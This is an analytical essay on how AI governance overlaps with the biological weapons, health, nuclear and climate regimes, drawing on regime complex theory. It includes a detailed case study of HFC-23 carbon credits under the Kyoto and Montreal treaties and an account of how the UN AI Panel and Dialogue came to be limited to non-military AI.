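# How AI governance interacts with the biological, nuclear, health and climate regimes

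## Regimes, their overlaps and the institutions concerned

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance consists of the laws, standards, agreements and institutions through which governments, companies and international organisations try to steer how people build and use AI. National authorities did most of the early work, but international organisations quickly caught up. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites a Council of Europe inventory that lists 166 initiatives from international organisations and 154 from national authorities between 2015 and 2021. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly intergovernmental dialogue.

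Many of the harms that worry AI policymakers lie in areas where states built institutions decades ago. An AI model that helps someone design a pathogen is a matter for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the World Health Organization (WHO). AI in nuclear power plants falls within the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and data centres' electricity use is relevant to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Their founding texts do not mention AI, and the newer AI bodies have no authority over these older institutions. It is therefore often unclear whose rules apply, where a government should take a complaint or proposal, and whether a second institution working on the same problem helps or hinders.

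Political scientists and lawyers have studied overlaps between regimes since the 1990s, mostly in trade and environmental policy. Their concepts apply fairly well to AI, but their findings may not, because weapons and fast-moving commercial technology give governments different reasons to cooperate or hold back.

### Regimes and regime complexes

Much of the field still uses the political scientist Stephen Krasner's 1982 definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which expectations converge in one area of international relations. Principles are shared beliefs about how the world works, norms are general standards of conduct, rules are specific commands and prohibitions, and decision-making procedures are how states make collective choices. A regime is thus wider than a treaty or an organisation. The nuclear non-proliferation regime, for example,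 includes the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the IAEA's inspections, but also export guidelines that supplier states follow without any treaty.

For a long time scholars studied regimes one at a time. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor argued that the growing number of agreements had made this untenable. They proposed a larger unit, the regime complex, defined as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". States create and maintain the agreements in separate forums with different participants, and no accepted ranking determines which agreement prevails when two conflict.

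Their case was the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and genes. For centuries anyone could take a sample of a plant and breed from it, a rule lawyers came to call the common heritage of mankind. Commercial breeding and then, from the 1970s, genetic engineering made the material far more valuable, and governments rewrote the rules in several forums at once. A 1961 convention on new plant varieties gave breeders a limited property right. Developing countries supplied much of the raw material and resented paying for the improved seed. In 1983 they responded through the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), with a non-binding Undertaking that declared all plant genetic resources, wild or improved, to be common heritage. By the early 1990s many of the same countries saw wild plants as a source of income, and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognised each state's sovereign rights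 over them and called for the profits to be shared. Trade negotiators wrote TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement of what became the World Trade Organization (WTO), which requires patents or some equivalent protection for plant varieties. The fifth element was a network of international crop gene banks.

Nearly the same states negotiated the biodiversity convention and TRIPS. But environment ministries sent the delegates to the first and trade ministries sent them to the second, and the two agreements ended up with different provisions on who should profit from plant genes.

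Raustiala and Victor draw three general lessons from this case. First, negotiators in a crowded field always have to work around what already exists. The TRIPS drafters found breeders' rights already in force and a bloc of states opposed to them, so they left the wording loose and promised a review. Second, contradictions tend to build up at the boundaries between regimes. The FAO could repair its own Undertaking with annexes in 1989 and 1991, but resolving the clash between its rules and the biodiversity convention took a new treaty. Third, broad negotiations with a public deadline tended to reach agreement by obscuring differences, while a narrow technical forum could sit idle until its members agreed and then act fast. These lessons come from a single case, which Raustiala and Victor themselves call unusually intricate.

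Writing on climate change in 2011, Robert Keohane and David Victor described regime complexes as falling between a single integrated regime and a set of unconnected arrangements. They argued that a loose structure lets governments adapt one part without waiting for the rest. In 2013, Amandine Orsini, Jean-Frédéric Morin and Oran Young defined a regime complex more narrowly, as three or more regimes with overlapping members whose interactions the participants recognise as potentially problematic. This definition excludes overlaps that nobody has noticed yet. Raustiala and Victor's looser wording suits AI better, because some overlaps between AI governance and other regimes are so recent that delegates have hardly begun to discuss them.

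Tallberg and colleagues describe AI governance as a regime complex with no central institution, and Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, likewise finds a set of young and partly overlapping arrangements. But a regime complex takes its boundary from an issue area, and the overlap between AI rules and the BWC lies in two areas at once. A government can present AI-assisted pathogen design as a disarmament, public health or AI safety problem. Each description points to a different forum, so the choice between them is itself political.

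### How one institution affects another

Oberthür and Gehring (2006), in *Institutional Interaction in Global Environmental Governance*, say that two institutions interact only when one causes a change in the other. If they share a subject, even for decades, without either affecting the other, that is mere coexistence. To establish an interaction, the analyst has to identify the source institution and the particular rule or decision that caused the change, the target institution and the part of it that changed, and the route between them. Each case covers influence in one direction, so two treaties that affect each other have to be traced as two separate cases.

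*Interplay*, a later chapter by Gehring and Oberthür (2008), sets out four such routes, based on three levels at which an institution has effects. The institution produces rules and shared knowledge (its output), these change what governments, firms and people do (the outcome), and the new behaviour alters what the institution exists to govern, such as the ozone layer (the impact). Two of the routes, knowledge and commitments from a source institution, change what the target institution's members decide. The other two, behaviour and side effects, change how well those decisions work but not the decisions themselves.

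The knowledge route, called cognitive interaction, has four steps. The source institution generates something new, such as a scientific report or a procedure that solves a regulatory problem. Somebody carries it into the target institution's negotiations. It changes how influential participants there rank their options, and this changes the collective decision. The two institutions need not share members or subject matter, and the carrier can be a diplomat, a secretariat or a campaign group. Sometimes the target institution's members adopt a useful model without being asked, as climate negotiators did with the ozone treaty's compliance procedure. In other cases the source institution asks for help, as when the World Customs Organization adapted its customs codes at the request of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species. Members will rarely grant a request that damages their own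 institution, so this route tends to produce benefits or have little effect.

Interaction through commitment needs more. States accept an obligation in one institution, and the obligation alters what they are willing to agree to in another. Some states must therefore belong to both, and the subjects must overlap. WTO members have promised not to discriminate against imported goods, which makes it harder for them to write trade sanctions into an environmental treaty. Whether such an effect helps or harms depends on how the two institutions differ:

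- If their objectives differ, as with free trade and environmental protection, the usual result is disruption and a quarrel over jurisdiction.
- If they share an objective but one has fewer members, the smaller group can go first and pull the larger one along. States found it easier to ban trade in hazardous waste in several regional agreements than under the global Basel Convention, and those agreements then heavily influenced the convention.
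- If they share objectives and members but have different instruments, moving an obligation across can strengthen it. Ministers at the North Sea Conferences made political promises on pollution, and a regional treaty then turned them into binding law.

Behavioural interaction occurs when rules under one institution lead firms, farmers or officials to act differently, and their actions help or hinder another institution's aims. This can happen without any decision by the second institution. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first climate treaty with binding emission targets for industrialised countries, gave credit for carbon stored in trees. This created an incentive to plant fast-growing monocultures at the expense of the varied forests that the biodiversity convention is meant to preserve.

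In the last route, impact-level interaction, one regime's effect on what it governs also changes what another regime governs. Gehring and Oberthür give the example of two fisheries bodies, one protecting cod and the other herring. Cod eat herring, so if the first body succeeds, there are fewer herring. In the same way, if trade rules raise economic growth and growth raises transport emissions, the trade regime undercuts the climate regime without having any rule about emissions.

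This scheme is a set of models, and Gehring and Oberthür acknowledge that models of this kind cannot be right or wrong in themselves. The models help analysts decide where to look, but they can miss some effects. The 2006 study left out impact-level effects because long causal chains make them so hard to trace. Cognitive interaction was rare among its cases, but that may only be because learning leaves little evidence. Oran Young, who wrote the foreword to that study, notes that other scholars disagree at a deeper level, because they think that dividing a group of linked institutions into pairs loses properties that only the whole group has.

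The source of an interaction between regimes has to be an institution. If data centres burn more gas, that is a problem for the climate regime, but it becomes an interaction only when an AI rule, a subsidy agreement or an international programme changes how much they burn.

### What governments do with overlap

Governments can make institutions fit together by nesting them, which means placing a narrower institution or rule inside a broader one whose terms it must respect. States did this when they put the Multi-Fibre Arrangement on textiles inside the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Nesting removes much of the doubt about which text prevails, but it also makes the narrower institution depend on how well the broader one fares. States seldom manage it for a subject that several older regimes already cover.

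Where no institution is nested within another, governments can engage in forum shopping, which means choosing the existing institution most likely to give them the result they want. Marc Busch studied this in trade disputes, where a complaining government can sometimes choose between a regional tribunal and the WTO. He found that governments consider both their immediate chance of winning and whether a ruling might set a precedent they would later want to use, or avoid, against other trading partners. In the plant case, developing countries went to the FAO, which was open to all and where they had a majority. The United States preferred the trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in exchange for intellectual property rules.

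Regime shifting is slower and more ambitious than forum shopping. It aims to change the set of institutions available, rather than to win one decision from those that already exist. Laurence Helfer, writing about intellectual property in 2004, described it as moving negotiations or standard-setting to another venue in order to change the rules themselves. Developing countries and campaign groups that had lost in the TRIPS talks took the subject to bodies concerned with biodiversity, health and human rights, and built up competing norms there. Regime shifting and forum shopping can be hard to tell apart until some years have passed. A related tactic, which Raustiala and Victor call strategic inconsistency, is to deliberately create a conflicting rule in one forum to force a change in another.

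Norm borrowing means copying another institution's rules, wording, procedures or organisational form. It corresponds to the variant of the knowledge route in which members adopt a model of their own accord. Gehring and Oberthür generally expect borrowing to strengthen the borrower, because its members adopt a model only if they find it useful, and they usually adapt it to their own needs. That seems a little generous, since negotiators short of time may also borrow a form because it is familiar. A procedure that works in one regime may depend on conditions that the other lacks, such as a material that inspectors can weigh.

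Two institutions have a mandate conflict when they cannot both fully carry out their tasks or rules in the same case. International law offers some general remedies, such as giving precedence to a later treaty over an earlier one or to a specific rule over a general one, but Gehring and Oberthür, like Raustiala and Victor, find these too weak or too vague to settle the difficult cases. Negotiators therefore often write savings clauses, which state how a new treaty relates to older ones. The drafters of the protocol on trade in genetically modified organisms spent much of their effort on one. Zelli (2011) defines regime conflict broadly enough to include clashes that do not come from legal incompatibility. For example, a health agency may have the task of getting pathogen data published quickly, while an AI rule keeps the same data out of training sets. Even if the agency's mandate and the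 AI rule were legally compatible, the staff carrying them out could still undo each other's work.

### Authority and division of labour

Recent scholarship in international political economy looks at two features to explain why some regime complexes work tolerably while others produce contradictions. The first is authority relations, meaning whether the institutions in a complex accept that one of them may set the terms for the rest. The second is institutional differentiation, meaning how the institutions divide work by function or by region. Where institutions do different jobs, a government that dislikes one of them cannot easily use another as a substitute. Both features are matters of degree, and they can vary independently.

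Where institutions have a clear leader and a clear division of labour, scholars expect consistent rules, little forum shopping and comparatively strong compliance. Dissatisfied states pursue their disputes inside the existing institutions because they have no alternative. Financial regulation is close to this arrangement. More than twenty bodies set standards for areas such as banking, securities and accounting under the Financial Stability Board. Where there is a leader but the institutions do similar jobs, scholars expect some conflict between rules, which the leader contains, as well as middling compliance and some regime shifting. The usual example is peacekeeping, where the UN stands above thirteen regional organisations.

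Climate governance has a division of labour but no accepted leader. The lack of substitute institutions discourages forum shopping, but nobody can reconcile rules that clash, so compliance should again be middling. Dissatisfied states tend to found new institutions. Outcomes should be worst in complexes with neither a division of labour nor an accepted leader. Their institutions compete to govern the same issues, governments choose the least demanding one, and behaviour changes little. Biodiversity, including the plant genetic resources described above, is in this group.

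A set of companion studies compared these expectations with eight regime complexes and found that most fitted. Nuclear arms control began with the Non-Proliferation Treaty at its centre and a sensible division of tasks around it. It later lost much of both and, as expected, compliance weakened. The euro crisis was an exception, because lenders with overlapping mandates and no settled ranking got more adjustment from debtor states than expected after the states behind the lenders made them collaborate. Eight complexes is a small sample, and the scholars who proposed the scheme also organised the test.

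The same scholars expect complexes for new issues to begin without a hierarchy or division of labour, because governments create new bodies without saying how they relate to the old ones, and AI seems to fit this pattern. They also conjecture that such complexes are unstable and become more ordered as some institutions lose out and others find a niche. The BWC, WHO, IAEA and climate convention already have niches, so their relations with the AI bodies would be more orderly than relations among the AI bodies. But this kind of differentiation also carries a danger, because each institution can treat a risk at the edge of its mandate as another's responsibility.

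### When overlap helps and when it harms

An overlap is reinforcing if it raises participation, information, stringency or compliance above what the affected institution would have had alone. It is fragmenting if it produces contradictory duties, weaker rules through forum shopping or wasteful duplication, or if it leaves a risk that no institution covers. Both definitions depend on a comparison, and the main difficulty is choosing the right one.

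The effect of a rule or decision on an older institution should be judged against the same institution, with the same member states and technology in the same years, but without that rule or decision. For a company's limits on biological misuse of its models, the right comparison is with the BWC as it would be today if the company had not adopted those limits, not with a BWC that had inspectors and a large budget. Any real overlap looks poor next to an ideal treaty, and that comparison is common in the argument over whether AI needs one central body.

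Each of the four gains needs its own evidence. Participation rises if states or firms accept a duty, or turn up and report, when they otherwise would not have. Information improves if members of the affected institution receive data or analysis they lacked and could not easily have obtained. Stringency rises if a duty becomes stricter, and compliance rises if somebody behaves differently. Copied wording, joint workshops and memoranda between secretariats show only a change in output. The workshops and memoranda are easy to count but may change very little.

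Similar timing does not show that one institution influenced another. If delegates in two institutions take up AI within a few months of each other, both may have reacted to the same new model. Evidence of influence would be a delegation that cites the other body's report, a draft that adopts its language, or a state that changes its position after accepting a commitment elsewhere. Without such evidence, coexistence is the safer reading, and probably the correct one fairly often, given how young the AI institutions are.

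Conflicts between regimes also get noticed more than synergies. Aggrieved parties complain, while, as Gehring and Oberthür point out, people tend to enjoy the benefits of overlap without remarking on them. In their own collection of environmental cases, synergy was more common than conflict. It is therefore hard to infer from a lack of complaints that an overlap had no effect, or from a loud dispute that it did net harm.

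Results can also be mixed. The biodiversity convention gave states that supply wild plants a claim to a share of the profits, which the breeders' convention had not. It also contained language on intellectual property that the US government and many firms regarded as an attack on TRIPS. The profit-sharing claim made the rules more stringent, while the intellectual property language created contradictory duties. Judging the overall result requires deciding which effect matters more for the risk concerned, and reasonable people can differ on that.

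### The older institutions

What an overlap can add depends on what the older institution already has. The five institutions below differ greatly, most of all in their ability to check what states do. Staff and budget figures are approximate.

| Institution | Members | Main legal powers | Staff and budget | Means of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nearly 190 states | Binding ban on biological weapons; complaints go to the UN Security Council | A support unit of about four people; roughly $2 million a year | None; states exchange yearly declarations |
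| World Health Organization (1948) | More than 190 states | Can adopt treaties, and health regulations that bind members unless they opt out | Several thousand staff; $4.2 billion for 2026–27 | State self-reports; voluntary outside evaluations |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (1957) | About 180 states | Concludes binding safeguards agreements; can report breaches to the Security Council | About 2,500 staff; regular budget of over €400 million a year | On-site inspection, material accounting, cameras and seals |
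| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) | 197 states and the European Union | Framework for further treaties, including the Paris Agreement of 2015 | About 400 staff; core budget of about €80 million for 2026–27 | National reports, with technical review by experts |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (1988) | 195 governments | None; assesses published research | A small secretariat; around 10 million Swiss francs a year; unpaid authors | None |

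The BWC prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, whatever technology a state uses to make them. Its only dedicated organisation is a small support unit in Geneva, and its members have disagreed about verification for decades. A state that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

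WHO has unusually strong rule-making powers on paper. Its constitution makes the International Health Regulations, which require governments to report dangerous outbreaks, binding on every member that does not reject them in time. WHO staff can query a government about an outbreak based on unofficial reports, but they cannot enter a country without its consent. The United States, long WHO's largest funder, completed its withdrawal in January 2026, and WHO has cut its budget and workforce heavily.

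The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges member states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, and many have also signed an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. The agency has much less authority over the safety of power plants. It publishes standards and sends review missions when invited, but national regulators make the binding decisions.

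Parties to the UNFCCC meet every year and decide by consensus because they have never agreed on a voting rule. Under the Paris Agreement, each government sets its own emissions target and must report on its progress. A compliance committee can advise governments but cannot penalize them.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a separate body founded by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme. Its volunteer scientists review the literature, and government delegates approve the summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for those governments to dispute the findings afterwards. In January 2026 the United States announced it would leave both the IPCC and the UNFCCC.

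## An earlier overlap: the ozone and climate treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Kyoto Protocol limited greenhouse gases. Both affected the same refrigerant plants, and the result is one of the best-measured interactions between two international regimes. For several years, climate payments gave those plants a reason to produce more of a waste product that is a potent greenhouse gas, and perhaps more of the ozone-depleting refrigerant as well. Governments have since tried several fixes, and atmospheric measurements provide an independent check on how well they worked, which is better evidence than any AI case has yet.

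### Two treaties and one factory

The refrigerant is HCFC-22, which is used in air conditioners and as a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. It harms the ozone layer less than the older chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and many manufacturers switched to it when the Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs. Richer countries helped pay for the switch in developing countries through the protocol's Multilateral Fund. The IPCC put the fund's spending at $250 million for conversions to HCFCs and nearly $130 million for conversions to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a related family that warms the climate but does not harm ozone. Developing countries faced no ceiling on HCFCs until 2013, and the ceilings have never covered HCFC-22 that factories use as raw material.

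Making HCFC-22 also creates a small amount of HFC-23, a waste gas with few uses. Most plants in industrialised countries installed equipment to burn it, while plants in developing countries released it into the air. Under Kyoto's accounting rules, each tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The ozone treaty had thus worsened one climate problem before the climate treaty affected the ozone regime. The ozone treaty still benefited the climate overall, because the CFCs it phased out are themselves powerful greenhouse gases.

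The influence in the other direction came from Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). A project that cut emissions in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. A government or company in an industrialised country could buy the credit and emit one tonne more than its own limit allowed. Even when the system worked as intended, the credits only moved reductions to where they were cheapest and did not lower global emissions. If a factory earned credits by destroying gas it would not have made without them, nothing offset the buyer's extra tonne, and global emissions rose.

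### What the waste gas was worth

A plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 generates 30 tonnes of HFC-23 at the 3% rate typical of plants in the scheme.

- 1,000 tonnes × 0.03 = 30 tonnes of HFC-23
- 30 tonnes × 11,700 = 351,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which earns 351,000 credits
- 351,000 credits × 10 euros = 3.51 million euros, or 3,510 euros per tonne of HCFC-22

The assumed credit price of 10 euros is realistic for the scheme's early years. HCFC-22 sold for about 1,600 euros a tonne in late 2005, and destroying the waste gas cost about 90 euros per tonne of HCFC-22. After that cost, the plant earned around 3,420 euros per tonne from the credits, more than twice what it received for the HCFC-22. At a credit price of only 5 euros, it could have given the HCFC-22 away and still taken in as much as a competitor outside the scheme.

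A plant could also earn more without making more refrigerant, by raising its waste rate. Each extra percentage point produced another 10 tonnes of HFC-23, worth 117,000 credits, for every 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22. Manufacturers normally try to keep the rate low because making HFC-23 wastes materials and energy. The American company DuPont had reduced it to 1.3% at its US plant.

Almost every HCFC-22 producer in the developing world joined. Their combined output in 2005 was about 237,000 tonnes, enough at a 3% waste rate for 83 million credits a year. At 10 euros each, those credits would be worth 830 million euros a year, whereas paying directly for the equipment and its running costs would have cost roughly $31 million. Credit prices peaked above 24 euros in 2008. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, 19 of these projects received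 over 540 million credits, around a third of all the credits the CDM issued.

### How the plants responded

The CDM's executive board recognised the danger early. It admitted only plants that had run for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, gave no credits for added capacity and capped the waste rate in a plant's baseline at 3%. The 19 plants declared rates averaging 2.99%. Output at participating plants also grew by about 50% over the baseline years, compared with the 33% analysts had expected. Both figures look suspicious, but neither proves much, because the board had chosen 3% as a rough average of the rates that producers in developing countries reported, and demand for air conditioning was rising fast.

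Comparing each plant's output over time gives better evidence. Lambert Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) used data from the registered projects and found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. But Carbon Pulse describes a study by the research institute Resources for the Future, which found that some plants had received too many credits and others too few, so the errors may have cancelled out. That would mean the scheme did little net damage to the climate, but it would not make the payments good value or show how much extra HCFC-22 the plants produced.

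The clearest test took place in Russia, where plants sold credits through a sister scheme called Joint Implementation, which covered countries with their own Kyoto targets and often left oversight to the host government. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes a study by Kollmuss and Schneider of all three registered Russian projects of this type. The projects covered two sites, each with one plant making HCFC-22 and another making sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even stronger greenhouse gas used to insulate electrical equipment. They compared the amounts of waste gas in the projects' monitoring reports with past output and with the projects' own forecasts.

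Two of the projects at first followed the CDM's safeguards against inflated waste, but in June 2011 they dropped the safeguards and applied the new calculation retroactively from January 2010. From the second quarter of 2011, waste generation of both gases jumped to levels the plants had never reached, and it stayed high. This timing fits managers responding to the new incentive, since a retroactive rule cannot change what a plant has already produced. The third project never had safeguards, and its waste also rose above historical levels once crediting began. Most of the increase at the four plants came from higher waste rates, and only a small part came from higher production. Kollmuss and Schneider estimate that 28 to 33 million credits were excess, or 66–79% of those issued for the periods without safeguards.

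Four plants is a small number, some monitoring reports are missing, and the study had no similar plants outside the scheme for comparison. Kollmuss said in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* that researchers could point to the facts but could not prove fraud. Still, all four plants changed abruptly when more waste began to earn more credits, which is hard to explain except as a response to that incentive. The projects also claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes of SF6 emissions a year, although Russia's reported emissions for 2000–2007 were only 28 to 53 tonnes a year. The auditing firm did not object, even when one site reported burning more HFC-23 than it had generated.

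Joint Implementation also required the host country to cancel one of its own emission allowances for each credit it issued, which in theory should have discouraged Russia from issuing inflated credits. But Russia had received far more allowances than it needed, so it could easily give some up.

The plants also inflated their SF6 waste, which the Montreal Protocol does not cover, so the usual account of this case as a clash between treaties is incomplete. Much of the fault lay in a rule that paid far more for destroying a gas than destruction cost, and it would have done so without any ozone treaty. The overlap added the possibility that climate money was subsidising a chemical the ozone regime was meant to phase out. The evidence for that is weaker, since it rests mostly on the growth of production in the baseline years.

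### Repairs

The CDM's limit on eligible plants held down the number of credits, but it left new plants with no payment for burning HFC-23 and, in most developing countries, no obligation to burn it. China wanted the scheme to admit new plants, and the EU opposed this because it would have rewarded further expansion. China taxed its producers' income from HFC-23 credits at 65%. In the example above, the tax would leave the plant about 1,230 of its 3,510 euros. At the 2008 peak price, however, even the taxed credits would have been worth more than the refrigerant.

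Stronger action came once the problem was public. A review in August 2010 held up more than 9 million credits from six projects, according to a briefing by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2010). In June 2011, the month the Russian projects dropped their safeguards, the EU adopted a regulation that barred HFC-23 credits from its carbon market from 2013. The CDM also revised its crediting rules for these plants. The EU had no authority over the CDM, but it was the main buyer of its credits, and its refusal removed most of the reason to produce extra HFC-23 and most of the reason to keep burning it. In 2015 China began a national programme to reduce the emissions, and in 2016 India ordered its producers to destroy all their HFC-23.

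The most ambitious repair was to control HFCs through the ozone regime. In Kigali in October 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down these gases, although they do not deplete ozone. This comes close to regime shifting, except that the climate regime kept its own reporting rules for the same gases. The treaty text published by the UK government (2024) requires each party to ensure that HFC-23 from plants making HCFCs or HFCs is "destroyed to the extent practicable" from 2020, or from the date it ratified if that was later. This duty replaced a price per tonne, so a plant gains nothing by generating more waste.

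What the obligation requires depends on the meaning of "practicable". *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) reports that projects receiving money from the Multilateral Fund may not emit more than 0.1% of the weight of the main product. Under that limit, the plant in the example could release one of its 30 tonnes. The standard is looser elsewhere. According to an industry page, *Measures Announced to Reduce Global HFC-23 Emissions*, the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, explained in 2020 that "practicable" could qualify either the destruction or the use of approved technology. The industry reads this as a duty to report.

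### Checking the reports against the air

Governments report that their plants now destroy nearly all their HFC-23, but the atmosphere contains far more of it than the reported figures account for. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) found that emissions rose after China and India, which together made 75% of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, started programmes to cut them.

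Adam and colleagues extended the measurements to 2023. They used readings from five long-running stations and a model of the atmosphere to estimate global HFC-23 emissions. Emissions peaked at about 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and fell to about 14,000 tonnes in 2023. For 2021, the last year with complete reports, they estimate 15,500 tonnes, while governments reported 2,800. The difference is nearly twice the roughly 7,000 tonnes that the 19 CDM plants had together planned to destroy each year.

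They also checked whether other sources could fill the gap, including the production of other fluorinated chemicals and reactions in the air. Even with the highest published estimates, about 10,900 tonnes remained unexplained. Readings from a station in South Korea indicate that eastern China accounts for roughly a third of the original gap. Emissions there in 2021–2023 were close to those of 2015, although China reported destroying 45% of the gas in 2015 and 99.8% from 2018. The stations provide little information about emissions from India or Russia. Adam and colleagues think under-reporting by HCFC-22 plants is the most likely explanation, but that an unknown source may also contribute.

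According to an EIA report, the parties adopted two decisions on HFC-23, but the treaty's expert panels still could not account for the measured emissions in their 2024 updates. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the parties discussed the discrepancy again when they met in Kigali in November 2026.

The amendment's results are mixed when compared with a world without it. Participation is high. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that 176 of the protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment. Information has improved because China began reporting its HFC-23 emissions to the UN Environment Programme in 2020, which let scientists compare the reported figure with their measurements. Compliance is much less certain. Emissions have fallen since 2019, but the Chinese and Indian programmes predate the new duty,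 so the whole decline cannot be due to the amendment.

The Kigali Amendment seems to have worked better for HFCs that companies make on purpose than for HFC-23, a by-product. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. Companies have to make or import the intentionally produced gases to sell them, so governments can check licences or customs forms. HFC-23 is mostly vented from the plants that produce it, and the regime depends on those plants to report how much they emit.

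Funding may also become a constraint. AllAfrica reports that the parties agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, down from a record $965 million in the previous three years. Carbon credits are also still in play, and EIA (2024) describes schemes that issue them for destroying ozone-depleting gases and HFCs, or propose to. EIA firmly opposes such credits, but the older schemes give it good reason to worry about how new ones would set their baselines.

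### How far one case, or many, can be generalised

In a 2006 study, Oberthür and Gehring tried to find out how often overlaps go wrong by collecting many cases, usually counted as 163. Contributors started with particular environmental treaties and EU laws and looked for interactions with other institutions. They classified each interaction by, among other things, whether it helped or hindered the institution it affected.

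Most of the interactions in this set were helpful, which is evidence against the assumption that overlap mostly causes trouble, but the proportion does not estimate how likely a new overlap is to help. The researchers did not draw a random sample, and they could include only interactions that somebody had noticed and could trace. A count also gives a copied reporting form the same weight as a scheme that issued hundreds of millions of credits. It is also unclear how many cases the HFC-23 story contains. If the CDM's effect on HCFC-22 plants and the later move to the ozone treaty are counted separately, the first was harmful and the second was at least partly helpful.

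The result is an even weaker guide to security regimes. Governments in environmental negotiations often disagree about who should pay, but they rarely fear that another party will use a shared procedure to prepare an attack. In arms control they do fear this, so they may refuse to share information that would help both institutions. Many small improvements also would not make up for a single rule that helped a state hide a weapons programme. Such a case would probably be missing from any collection, because a hidden laboratory leaves no trace comparable to that of HFC-23. Researchers found the HFC-23 discrepancy because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and stays there for more than two centuries, so anyone with the right instrument can measure it.

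## The UN's AI bodies and the exclusion of military AI

Governments guard information about weapons much more closely than information about refrigerants. The two AI bodies that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 do not cover military AI, which other UN forums had already begun to address. This split follows an old boundary between UN committees, but AI is hard to divide this way because a weapons laboratory can use the same model as a university.

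### What the General Assembly created

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually cited as resolution 79/325, sets up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel). The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year it must write one summary report on existing research into AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and it can add shorter thematic briefs. Its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, much like those of the IPCC.

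The Secretary-General recommends members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees are ineligible, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

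The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN AI Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups, held for up to two days alongside an existing UN conference. Its regular output is a non-binding summary by two co-chairs. The resolution lists seven topics, including safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity between countries, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. The list omits weapons, disease, nuclear safety and climate, but the UN AI Dialogue is also meant to help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, which cover health and climate.

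The Assembly set the following timetable:

- In July 2026 the Dialogue met for the first time, in Geneva, and the Panel presented its first report.
- In May 2027 the Dialogue meets again, in New York. Its co-chairs will also consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance.
- The results go to a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Governments can then decide whether the two bodies continue.

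The Dialogue's future is less certain than the Panel's. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion in which policy experts noted that the Panel has a three-year remit, while the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. Neither body has its own budget. The UN Secretariat supports them from existing resources, and the Assembly has encouraged governments, companies and foundations to donate.

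The Assembly did not place either body under an older regime or give it authority over one. It encouraged the UN's specialised agencies to consider the two bodies' work when they help countries build AI capacity, but only within the agencies' own mandates. WHO, for example, can use the Panel's findings but does not have to.

### How the exclusion became stricter

The preamble of resolution 79/325 limits the resolution, and the activities of both bodies, to the "non-military domain". A preamble normally explains a resolution and leaves the instructions to the numbered paragraphs, but the Panel has treated this one as a firm limit on what it can study.

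Three drafts from the negotiations show how the limit developed. In the second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, the words "non-military domain" described only the scope of the Global Digital Compact's commitments. Nothing in the draft stopped the Panel from assessing a military use of AI, though a reader might have inferred that the new bodies would have the same scope as the Compact.

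In the third revision of the UN General Assembly resolution, dated 24 June 2025, the negotiators wrote that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. This still left some room for the bodies it creates to examine military AI, because a resolution can omit a subject without forbidding those bodies from considering it.

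Negotiators removed that leeway in the fourth revision of the UN General Assembly's draft, dated 17 July. They replaced "focuses on" with "limited to" and extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. They also dropped the reference to development or use, so the exclusion covered all AI for military purposes. The Assembly adopted this wording almost unchanged on 26 August.

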